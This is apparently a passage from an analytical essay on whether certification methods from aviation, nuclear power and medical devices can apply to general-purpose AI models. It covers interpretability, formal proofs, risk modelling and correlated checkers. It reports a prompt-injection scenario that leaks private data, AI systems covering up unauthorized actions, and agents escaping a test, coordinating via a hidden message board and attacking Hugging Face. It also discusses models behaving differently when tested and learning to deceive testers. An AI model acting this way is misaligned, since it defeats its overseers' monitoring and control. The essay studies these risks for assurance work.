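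The FDA's advisers on digital health discussed these problems in November 2024 and generative AI for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any such device. The agency asked them to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes for an adult with depression. It then asked about versions that patients could use without a doctor or that made their own diagnoses, changes that would each remove a person who might notice the chatbot doing harm.

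Developers have had more success when they put a broad model inside a narrow product. In early 2025 the FDA cleared software from Aidoc that moves scans with suspected rib fractures up a radiologist's queue. Aidoc built it on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA had to judge only the rib-fracture software, which has defined inputs and outputs. The clearance is good evidence that a regulator can evaluate a product built on a broad model, but it provides no assurance about the model's other uses.

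Other products need no review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies.

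This could cover some tools based on language models, and it relies on the doctor to catch mistakes. That is reasonable if the doctor has time and can check the sources. But a language model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and a busy doctor may accept it. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would catch the problem when it rated how serious an MCAS failure would be.

### Where the three fields agree

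The regulators arrived at similar limits from very different starting points.

| Field | Task | Version | Role | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One function in a stated operating domain | Frozen, with controlled updates | Mostly advice, at level C or below | The June 2026 concept paper explores systems with no person involved |
| Nuclear power | Set by the plant's safety case | Managed throughout its life | Support for staff, in the known cases | None known in a safety function |
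| Medical devices | A stated intended use | Frozen, or changed under an agreed plan | Usually support for a clinician | IDx-DR gives a result without a specialist |

Each limit makes testing more useful. A fixed task lets engineers define what counts as an error, and a frozen version keeps earlier test results relevant. An error does less damage when the system has a limited role, so the regulator can accept an error rate high enough to measure. Counting failures works for driverless cars under largely the same conditions.

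The exceptions suggest that regulators can relax one limit if they keep the others. IDx-DR works without a specialist, but it had one task, fixed software and a trial large enough to measure its error rate. The FDA's change plans allow new versions only if the intended use stays the same and the tests are agreed beforehand. EASA's ideas for advanced automation go furthest, but they are still proposals.

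## Can a general-purpose model be certified by how it was built?

The neural networks that regulators have accepted so far mostly do one job each. A general-purpose model has no single job, which undermines much of what development assurance depends on. DO-178C works for aircraft software because engineers know what each program is for and what would happen if it failed. They can write down what the program should do, trace each requirement to code, state the conditions of use and control every change. They also have decades of experience with safe products made in much the same way.

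### Hazards without a known function

Avionics developers grade a program by the worst failure it could contribute to, but for a language model that failure depends on how the customer uses it. A mistake may cost a law firm money if the model is summarising contracts, but it may kill a patient if a hospital lets the same model adjust infusion pumps. A developer who assumed the worst use would have to put every model at level A, the strictest level, and one who assumed the typical use would give the hospital far too little assurance. Avionics developers don't face this choice, because the authorities approve software only as part of a particular product.

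A model can also do harm while working as intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises AI developers for treating a model as safe if it does what its makers want. Safety engineers treat the makers' intentions as requirements, and ask separately what harm the system could do while meeting them. For example, a model that answers chemistry questions accurately meets its requirement even if the person asking plans to poison someone. DO-178C leaves the question of what harm a system could do to the aircraft's separate safety process, but no equivalent process covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

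### From requirements to behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. These are requirements of a sort, but they are written in ordinary language and often leave the model to weigh one principle against another. Avionics developers refine their requirements until a programmer can code from them, whereas AI developers use theirs to choose training examples and grade answers, and training then produces the model's behavior.

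Khlaaf writes that the design of a learned system determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Even if a company wrote perfect requirements and trained the model exactly as planned, an assessor would still not know whether the finished model met the requirements.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly argue that a safety case can set out the reasons for believing a system is safe but cannot create them, so somebody has to design them into the system. Engineers who want to use an old component in a new aircraft can sometimes discover those reasons afterwards by studying how the component works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be infeasible for machine learning, which lacks the structure that could supply those reasons.

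### Could interpretability replace traceability?

Interpretability researchers look for that structure inside trained networks. If they could work out what each part of a model does, an assessor might be able to trace requirements to those parts after training, though not before. This would be particularly useful because an assessor can learn almost nothing about a neural network from test coverage.

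Several results from 2026 about neurons are encouraging. Neurons are small units inside a network that each become active on certain inputs and then push the output in a fixed direction. Many researchers had given up on reading them one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, found that short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would be active.

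Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

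The John neuron also shows how far this is from traceability. An assessor can learn what the neuron does, but no requirement called for it. Training produced it because it helps the model predict text. Avionics developers who find code that no requirement explains must justify it or remove it. Nearly everything in a language model is unexplained in this sense, so an assessor could have a label for every neuron and still be unable to link them to what anyone intended.

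An inventory can still expose things that nobody wanted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Inspecting the network therefore improves on relying on training records alone, because it would have given reason to doubt a developer's record that the knowledge had been removed.

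The main limit is completeness. In avionics, developers account for all their code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 460,000 neurons, so an auditor who could explain 99% of them would still have about 4,600 unexplained, and a rare but dangerous behaviour might depend on those. Understanding each neuron would not be enough either, because behaviour comes from many neurons acting together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

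The connections between parts are harder to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that two parts can be strongly connected yet never active together in practice, and a reader could easily mistake such a connection for a function of the model. The model studied had a single layer, whereas commercial models have many. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether its techniques apply to those companies' unpublished models.

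Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens and find its cause. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more.

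A regulator who required full understanding of a model today would approve nothing, though such understanding may eventually be possible. Treating partial understanding as equivalent to traceability would overrate it. For now, interpretability is most useful as an extra inspection and for investigating incidents.

### Khlaaf's case for an operating domain

Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models need a stated operating domain, as driverless cars do. Without one, a model has so many possible applications that nobody can assess its risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody has a method for certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore thinks it is unproductive to assume that somebody must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

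Khlaaf suggests describing each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes data take into and out of the system, the groups who might suffer disproportionate harm, and the assets that need protection. The developer or customer would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. The same hazard can have different consequences in different uses. For example, an invented quotation is embarrassing in a school essay, but in a legal brief it may cause someone to lose a court case.

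On this view, a regulator could certify only specific uses of a model, not the model itself. The FDA did this when it cleared Aidoc's rib-fracture software, which runs on a broader model. The European Union's AI Act also attaches many of its duties to uses it classes as high-risk. Stettinger and colleagues' *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses operating domains to assess such systems against the Act's requirements.

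Certifying specific uses is the most promising way to apply development assurance to these models, but it does not cover the harms that worry many people most. Someone who wants help with a poison will not apply for a certificate, and if the general model stays on sale, its uncertified uses may be unsafe even if the certified ones are safe.

The regulator could also limit how people use the general model. Operating limits work for aircraft because trained pilots follow them and airlines can lose their licences. A chatbot's users can lie about who they are and what they want, so the developer has to build the limits into the product, for example by blocking certain subjects or checking customers' identities. The filter that blocks a subject is often another learned system, so the assessor has to ask the same questions about it as about the model.

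A narrow use may also be broader than it looks. A tool that only summarises contracts has to read whatever the other side's lawyers put in them, which could include hidden instructions to leave out an awkward clause. The operating domain therefore has to include hostile documents, and it is hard to know when a list of them is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention another option: putting a component that nobody can assure into a design that requires little or no trust in it. Suppose a language model proposes doses for an infusion pump. A short conventional program could refuse any dose above the patient's limit, and engineers could apply all of DO-178C to that program. The model could still propose too low a dose, so the check protects only against hazards that a simple rule can recognise.

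### Changes and track records

A developer can freeze a model's weights, label each version and record who uses it. This configuration control carries over from aviation almost unchanged, but it does not let the developer confine the effects of a change. When avionics engineers edit one function, they can trace which requirements it affects and repeat the relevant tests. But further training can alter any of a model's weights, so a developer who trains a model to write better code may also change how it answers medical questions, and must repeat the medical tests to find out. A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, for example when a customer gives it new instructions or connects it to a new tool.

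Aviation can partly make up for gaps in its reasoning with a good safety record, but AI developers have much less of a record to offer. Lindsey acknowledges that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

Even a clean record would be fairly weak evidence, because developers keep changing how they train their models. If Downer is right that airliners became reliable because manufacturers kept building much the same aircraft, AI developers give up that advantage every time they release a substantially new model. They could recover some of it by changing their models less and waiting longer between releases, but they would probably lose customers to faster competitors.

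### The parts that carry over

Several aviation practices would be useful for general-purpose models even if they cannot establish that a model is safe. One example is keeping records of training data. If a developer discovers that someone planted false medical advice in a dataset, good records will show which models were trained on it. Khlaaf wants assurance to cover this "data lineage", meaning where the data came from and what happened to them before training.

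The ordinary software around a model needs ordinary assurance too. Khlaaf mentions a NaN ("not a number") error in such software that led to uncontrolled acceleration. DO-178C's methods still work on this code, so the difficulty of understanding the weights is little excuse for neglecting it.

Independent checking also carries over to general-purpose models, provided the checker has a specific claim to test. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, called for treating independence as a pillar of auditing. It added that, without legal standards, audits can have a meaningful effect only if they assess specific claims that developers can be held to. For example, an auditor can repeat the test behind the claim that a model refused all 2,000 requests in a test set, and possibly refute it,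 but has little to work with if the developer claims only that the model is safe.

Loose terms make such checks harder. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers often use the term for people who try to get harmful answers from a model so that the company can retrain it. Khlaaf would call this stress testing. Such testing is worthwhile, but a reader who knows the older meaning may assume the company also tested whether it could detect an attack.

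Finally, regulators can demand more work where failure would be worse. This requires only a rough ranking of harms, not precise failure rates. But most of these practices help an assessor decide how far to trust the developer's evidence. They would fit mainly into the supporting argument that Holloway found in DO-178C. The main argument, that the product meets its requirements, would still be missing.

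### How safety frameworks compare with DO-178C

Leading AI developers have written their own rules for handling dangerous models, and some laws now require them to publish those rules. These safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to development assurance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reached the "High" threshold in any of these categories needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

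| | DO-178C | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the grade | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft | What the model could do or help someone do |
| When developers learn the grade | Normally before they write the code | From tests during and after training |
| Who accepts the result | The aviation authority | The company's leaders, advised by an internal group |
| Who can change the rules | Standards bodies, subject to the authorities' acceptance | The company |

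Grading a model by its capabilities makes sense when its function isn't known. The company doesn't have to predict which customer will misuse the model, only whether the model could help someone who tried. The weakness is that an AI developer may learn that a model is dangerous only when it is nearly finished, too late to have built it more carefully. Avionics developers know the software level in advance, so they can do the extra work as they write the program.

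Partly for this reason, the safeguards mostly concern what happens around the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users and protecting the weights from theft. A framework of this kind contains few rules about how to train a model, whereas DO-178C has objectives for each step from requirements to finished code. An assessor who confirmed that the company had followed its framework would therefore learn more about the safeguards than about how well the company had made the model.

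The other large difference is independence. At level A, someone other than the author has to check the work for more than a third of the objectives, and the authority can refuse approval at the end. OpenAI's internal group could only advise the leaders, who were also responsible for the company's commercial success. The framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it met certain conditions, including saying so publicly. Boeing faced commercial pressure too, but it could not have lowered its software levels even if Airbus had lowered its own.

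Safety frameworks are therefore fairly weak evidence about a model, though they are much better than no stated rules. They commit a company to run certain tests and act on the results, and outsiders can notice if it doesn't.

### The proposal to replace process with proof

If evidence about how a developer built a model is too weak, one alternative is to prove something about the finished system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which anybody can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

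One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. A proof would show that the risk of harm from a requested sequence stays below a cautious limit. If this worked, it would be much better than process evidence, because it would cover rare cases that no test had tried and hold against an attacker searching for a harmful request that the machine would accept.

Andrew Dickson objects that the proposal asks far too much of the world model. Engineers who used formal methods to check part of the Perseverance rover's landing system could prove that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body, and in 2022 it was an achievement to simulate even 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

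Even a perfect theory of biology would need data about the body it was applied to. Researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson also points out that a person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the one the proof describes.

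Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to make proof feasible. If the DNA machine makes only sequences from an approved list, it does not need a simulation of the human body. A simple program can enforce that rule, and engineers can prove that it does. This answer is sound, but the people who write the list must still work out which sequences are safe, and researchers who need a new sequence cannot use the machine to make it. The more freedom the user has, the more the proof depends on a good model of the world.

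### What the 2026 proofs changed

Dickson expected AI to help write proofs long before it helped model the world. Work that Anthropic reported in October 2026 fits that prediction. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, had taken about 20 person-years. According to EconoTimes, Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries took a few weeks.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which run a program on unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned what each test checks into a statement about every input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof, and a small trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq checked it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines of Rocq, far more than any team of people could review.

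Nobody has to review the proofs, or know how Claude was trained or how carefully it worked, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. This is the opposite of development assurance, since people can trust the product even though no one fully understands the system that made it. For software that people can specify exactly, a regulator could reasonably start to ask for more proof and less paperwork about how the software was developed.

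The libraries were a favourable case because "does not crash" means much the same for every program, and the fuzz tests already defined what to check. Even so, Claude could not prove every target it tried. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in saying this, but Keles, who is also optimistic about the technology, likewise warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

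### Why the proofs stop at the weights

Suppose Claude proved that the program that runs a language model never crashes. The program reads the weights from a file, and the proof would cover any file of the right size and format. If someone replaced the weights of a model that refuses to help hackers with those of a model trained to help them, the proof would still be valid. An assessor therefore could not use it to determine which model is running.

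A proof about a model's behaviour must account for its weights. Researchers produced such proofs in 2017 for experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons. It took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so researchers could state exactly what it should recommend when the other aircraft was close. Current language models are vastly larger. Size may become less of an obstacle as AI gets better at mathematics, but there would still be no exact definition of "real help" to a hacker.

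A proof about the software around a model is useful for containment because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. Engineers could prove that a program never lets the model delete a hospital's records, whatever text the model produces. As long as the program is the only route to the records, that guarantee would still hold if the model was retrained, if a user was malicious, or even if the model tried to get around it. But it would not stop the model from giving a doctor convincing but wrong advice, because the model has to be able to talk to the doctor to be useful.

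## Can a general-purpose model be given a nuclear-style risk figure?

AI companies' safety frameworks grade a model by what it could do, without estimating how likely it is to cause harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a company using such a framework cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Nuclear regulators can at least try to answer these questions, because probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives them a calculated frequency to compare with a limit. In 2025 two research groups published attempts to do something similar for AI.

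### From a list of hazards to a risk level

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe the broader method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors examine four kinds of system characteristics: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each characteristic, they ask what harm would become possible if it alone reached the highest plausible level. They look for harm from competence, such as a well-planned theft, and from incompetence, such as a bad forecast that disrupts a financial market. In more thorough assessments, they also consider how two characteristics could combine.

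The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. They can work forwards from the AI system, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one example, an outsider plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the outsider.

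Finally, the assessors place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, then look up the risk level in a table. Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten. Severity can also depend on money, jobs or damage to the environment.

| Severity (deaths, at least) | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (1) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
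| Tragic (20) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Severe (700) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Devastating (40,000) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Extreme (3.5 million) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic (500 million) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose there is a 50% chance somebody tries the document trick this year, a 30% chance the document gets past the filter, and a 10% chance the assistant then obeys it. The 30% might come from testers who tried to beat the filter, while the other two figures would be guesses. Multiplying them gives 1.5%. A loss of $20 million counts as marginal, so the risk level would be 4. If the filter actually lets through only 10% of such documents, the level drops to 3. A threefold error therefore moves the result by one level, which is sensible precision for figures like these.

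The summary is less satisfactory because it reports the highest level of any scenario instead of adding the scenarios up. If there were 50 independent scenarios, each severe and each with a 1 in 200 chance of happening, every one would be at level 5, so the summary would report 5. The chance that at least one happens would be about 22%, which would put the group at level 7. But when assessors disagree, they keep the highest well-argued estimate, which pushes the result up. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel.

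### A ransomware estimate, step by step

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in more detail, following the steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The expected harm per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success.

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a program connected to the internet, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated what this risk would be without AI. They began with "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger gang, and narrowed them down.

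| Step | Number left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | 700 | Assumed gang sizes, guided by one gang known to have had about 190 |
| Skilled groups of about ten people | 200 | Judgement |
| Those that attack businesses of this size (40%) | 80 | Judgement, guided by data on victims |
| Those that both steal and encrypt files (40%) | 32 | A published figure, chosen from several that conflict |
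| Those that get in through a software flaw (29%) | About 10 | A published figure for real attacks |

They estimated how many attempts a group could make in a year in three ways. The estimate was about 150 based on staff time, 350 based on the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to staff time.

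For an attempt to succeed, the group must get into the network (60%), run its own code (50%), gain an administrator's powers (70%), explore the network (85%), spread to other machines (65%), collect files (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%), send the files out (85%) and encrypt the originals (80%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked, so the chance of completing all of them is

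$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 6.4\%$$

Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed about 128 times a year. If 30% of victims pay, that is about 38 ransoms. If those ransoms average the $100,000 that the groups are assumed to aim for, the groups would collect $3.8 million a year. Victims would have other losses as well.

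This multiplication uses only the most likely values. Murray and colleagues gave each input a range and had a computer draw from the ranges many times, as nuclear analysts do. The number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts by each from 75 to 500, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

The percentages for the individual steps are mostly judgement, informed by scattered facts about how small companies protect themselves. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet. The word "attempt" also has no agreed meaning. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per criminal by the researchers' estimate, presumably because it included every scan or email.

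The inputs also depend on one another. The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts both assume that about 10% succeed, but the probabilities of the individual steps multiply to 6.4%. A critic who corrected the success rate would also need to revisit the number of attempts. Readers could easily miss this dependence if they saw only the final number, but it is fairly easy to find in the published working.

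### What AI adds to the estimate

To gauge how much AI would help the attackers, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to re-estimate the inputs, assuming the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a standard hacking test. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The nine gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

Small improvements multiply in such a calculation. Suppose AI lets each group make 50% more attempts, raises the chance of getting in from 60% to 75%, and raises the chance of running code from 50% to 60%. The number of ransoms then rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.2, or 2.25, from 38 to about 86.

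The experts' estimates at this stage were all judgement, because no data link scores on hacking tests to success in real attacks. One expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was assumed to be.

Experts' time is expensive, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. In a comparison on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model's and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

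In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it seemed to reduce it. The simulated experts' rationale was that clumsy tools might hinder a skilled attacker. The researchers also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which cut out the high values that pull up an average. Part of the apparent reduction in risk therefore came from a change in how the uncertainty was described. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

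### Who would calculate and who would check

A regulator who wanted such figures would have to decide who produces them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the cyberattack study, compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and suggest one possible arrangement for AI. Developers would have to model the risks of their own systems, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for use. They leave the limits to policymakers, because how much risk to accept is a political question.

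This lets the people who know the system best do the modelling while people with no product to sell set the limit, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with plant owners. But AI risk estimates would be much harder to audit. In the ransomware estimate, the researchers assumed that 40% of groups both steal and encrypt files. They also found reports that 83% or more of ransomware cases involve stolen data, though some of those may involve no encryption. Using 83% would raise the number of groups from about 10 to 19. An auditor could not call either choice a mistake, and a developer whose result was close to the limit would have a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

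Regulators could set the disputed inputs themselves. British nuclear inspectors did much the same when they capped the reliability an owner could claim for software. Every developer would then use the same assumptions, so differences between their results would come from the systems. The totals would depend partly on convention, but they would be harder to manipulate.

Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries combine calculated risks with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the calculated risk, such as the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers can offer few firm guarantees about systems whose workings they do not understand, so they call for research into AI that people can verify. Until that research succeeds, an AI regulator would have to rely more on calculated risks than a nuclear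 regulator does, and with worse data.

### Unlisted accidents and unmeasured parts

PRA covers only the accidents that analysts list. Nuclear analysts have missed important ones, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, but they have a large advantage because the accidents they fear most all end with overheated fuel. They can work backwards from that one event through a fixed set of pumps, pipes and cables. A general-purpose model could contribute to a theft, an epidemic or a power cut, and each would need its own fault tree.

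Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and offer their headings as a way to sample them. That is better than starting from whichever risks are in the news. An assessor using the headings might well have listed "agents escape from a test" before OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. But sampling cannot show how much risk lies in the omitted scenarios, so the sum of the listed risks is not an upper limit on the total.

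Murray and colleagues start from the situation without AI and estimate how much AI changes it, which creates a further problem for new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so an analyst would have to invent the number of future attackers. The method therefore works best for crimes that are already common and worst for the new dangers that people often have in mind when they ask for a risk figure.

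PRA also needs failure rates for a plant's parts, which the owners can often measure. Nobody has such rates for a language model's neurons, or a way to combine them into the chance of a dangerous answer. Assessors can instead measure the whole system, for example by counting how often testers get past its safeguards. That rate depends on who the testers are and how hard they try, and it may change with the next version.

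The cyberattack study partly avoids this difficulty because its calculation uses the steps of an attack, which security companies have seen many times. The same approach could work for other kinds of misuse if people have done something similar without AI. It helps little with harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative.

### Copies of one model

Developers often use one AI system to check another. If a checker misses one dangerous action in 100, three checkers that fail independently would all miss the same action one time in a million. That calculation is badly wrong if the three are copies of one model. Suppose half the misses are random and the other half come from a blind spot that every copy shares. All three then miss about one dangerous action in 200, 5,000 times the independent rate, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly reduce it.

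This is the same problem as with the generators, and the remedy is similar. Using a different model as the checker should help, though models trained on much the same text may share some blind spots, as separately written programs do. A simple conventional program or a person is more likely to fail in different ways. Having a model check its own copies is probably the worst arrangement, because whatever leads one copy to do something harmful may also lead another to approve it.

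Agents that can communicate create another kind of dependence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The total alone does not rule out independence, because 1,200 separate agents that each had a 58% chance of attacking would produce about the same number. The message board is stronger evidence against independence, since it let one agent's discovery influence what the others did. An analyst who treated the agents as separate parts would have been relying on their isolation, which was itself a safeguard that failed. Two generators can fail together from a shared cause such as contaminated fuel, but agents can also fail together because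 one passes on what it has learned. This was one incident in a test, so it cannot show how often agents would cooperate like this elsewhere. It is still enough to require anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several agents to show that the failures are independent.

Wisakanto and colleagues list failures shared by several AI systems as a topic for future research. Murray and colleagues handle a simpler form of dependence by tying many of their inputs to test scores, so a more capable AI can raise the chance of success at several steps at once.

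### A part that looks for the gap

A pump does not wait until the backup is out of service before it breaks down. An agent pursuing a goal may do something like that, because it can look for the moment or the route that gives it the best chance. Suppose there are 100 ways out of a test environment, and each has a separate 1% chance of being open. An agent that stumbles on one at random has a 1% chance of getting out. An agent that tries them all has a chance of

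$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Because the barriers are the same in both cases, the analyst has to estimate how persistently the agent will search, which depends on what it is trying to achieve. According to METR, the agents in the July attack seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. An analyst who had asked what the agents stood to gain might have predicted their behaviour better than one looking for a random failure rate.

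People who attack computers also pursue goals, and Murray and colleagues still assign them probabilities. This is reasonable for a large population of criminals whose past behaviour gives some idea of what they will do next, although they change their methods and the study does not model how defenders might respond. It is much less reasonable for a new AI system, which has no past behaviour to go on.

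Testing is also a problem. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. They can find hidden failures by testing equipment before anyone needs it. But in MIRI's December 2025 essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer warns that training an AI to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive the testers, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should stop trying to build superhuman AI, but the essay gives the engineer's own views.

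A backup generator runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI system may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does, more tests of the same kind will make the estimated failure rate more precise without making it more accurate.

### Rough numbers and false authority

Murray and colleagues defend publishing figures despite these problems, arguing that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a good precedent. Its meltdown estimate was unreliable, but Lewis and colleagues could say exactly what was wrong with it because its working was published. They could not have criticised a statement that meltdowns were "very unlikely" as usefully. Similarly, a reader who thinks the 40% in the ransomware estimate is wrong can replace it and see how the result changes.

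The history of that study also supports the other side, because its public summary left out much of the uncertainty, and people can easily repeat a number without its error bars. Murray and colleagues say that their figures should not be used directly for decisions, but they also hope that such work will help regulators set limits on risk. Once a limit exists, officials will need an estimate to compare with it, and a company whose estimate is just below the limit will say that its product has passed.

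The engineer's essay shows how persuasive a very rough number can be. It takes its figure for the likelihood that AI causes human extinction from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. By comparison, the largest single risk that managers in well-run oil and gas companies routinely accept is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere was above three in a million. Even if the survey's lower answer is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 50 in a million, which is above Compton's limit.

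The engineer admits that the comparison is loose, since it compares the total risk from a field with the annual risk from one plant. The larger weakness is that a survey answer isn't calculated from accident sequences. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and other physicists could check their work, but a reader who doubts the 5% has no step to correct. The survey is decent evidence that many experts are worried, which may be reason enough for caution, but it doesn't serve the purpose that defenders of rough numbers give for using them.

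A regulator could therefore give little weight to the overall risk figure but ask developers to publish the scenarios, inputs and ranges behind it. These would show which assumptions matter most and which safeguards deserve more money. Lewis and colleagues gave the nuclear regulator much the same advice in 1978.

The essay says that, as far as the engineer knows, no major AI developer has published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. A developer that published one would probably get the total wrong, but it would have to say which safeguards it was counting on and how often it expected each to fail.

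## Can a general-purpose model be approved by trial, like a drug?

To calculate a risk, analysts need a list of the ways harm could happen, and nobody can complete that list for a general-purpose model. Researchers who run a trial don't need the list, because they give people the product and count what happens, even if they can't explain it. Drug agencies have approved medicines this way for decades without a full understanding of the human body, so many people have proposed a similar agency for AI.

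### The case for an FDA for AI

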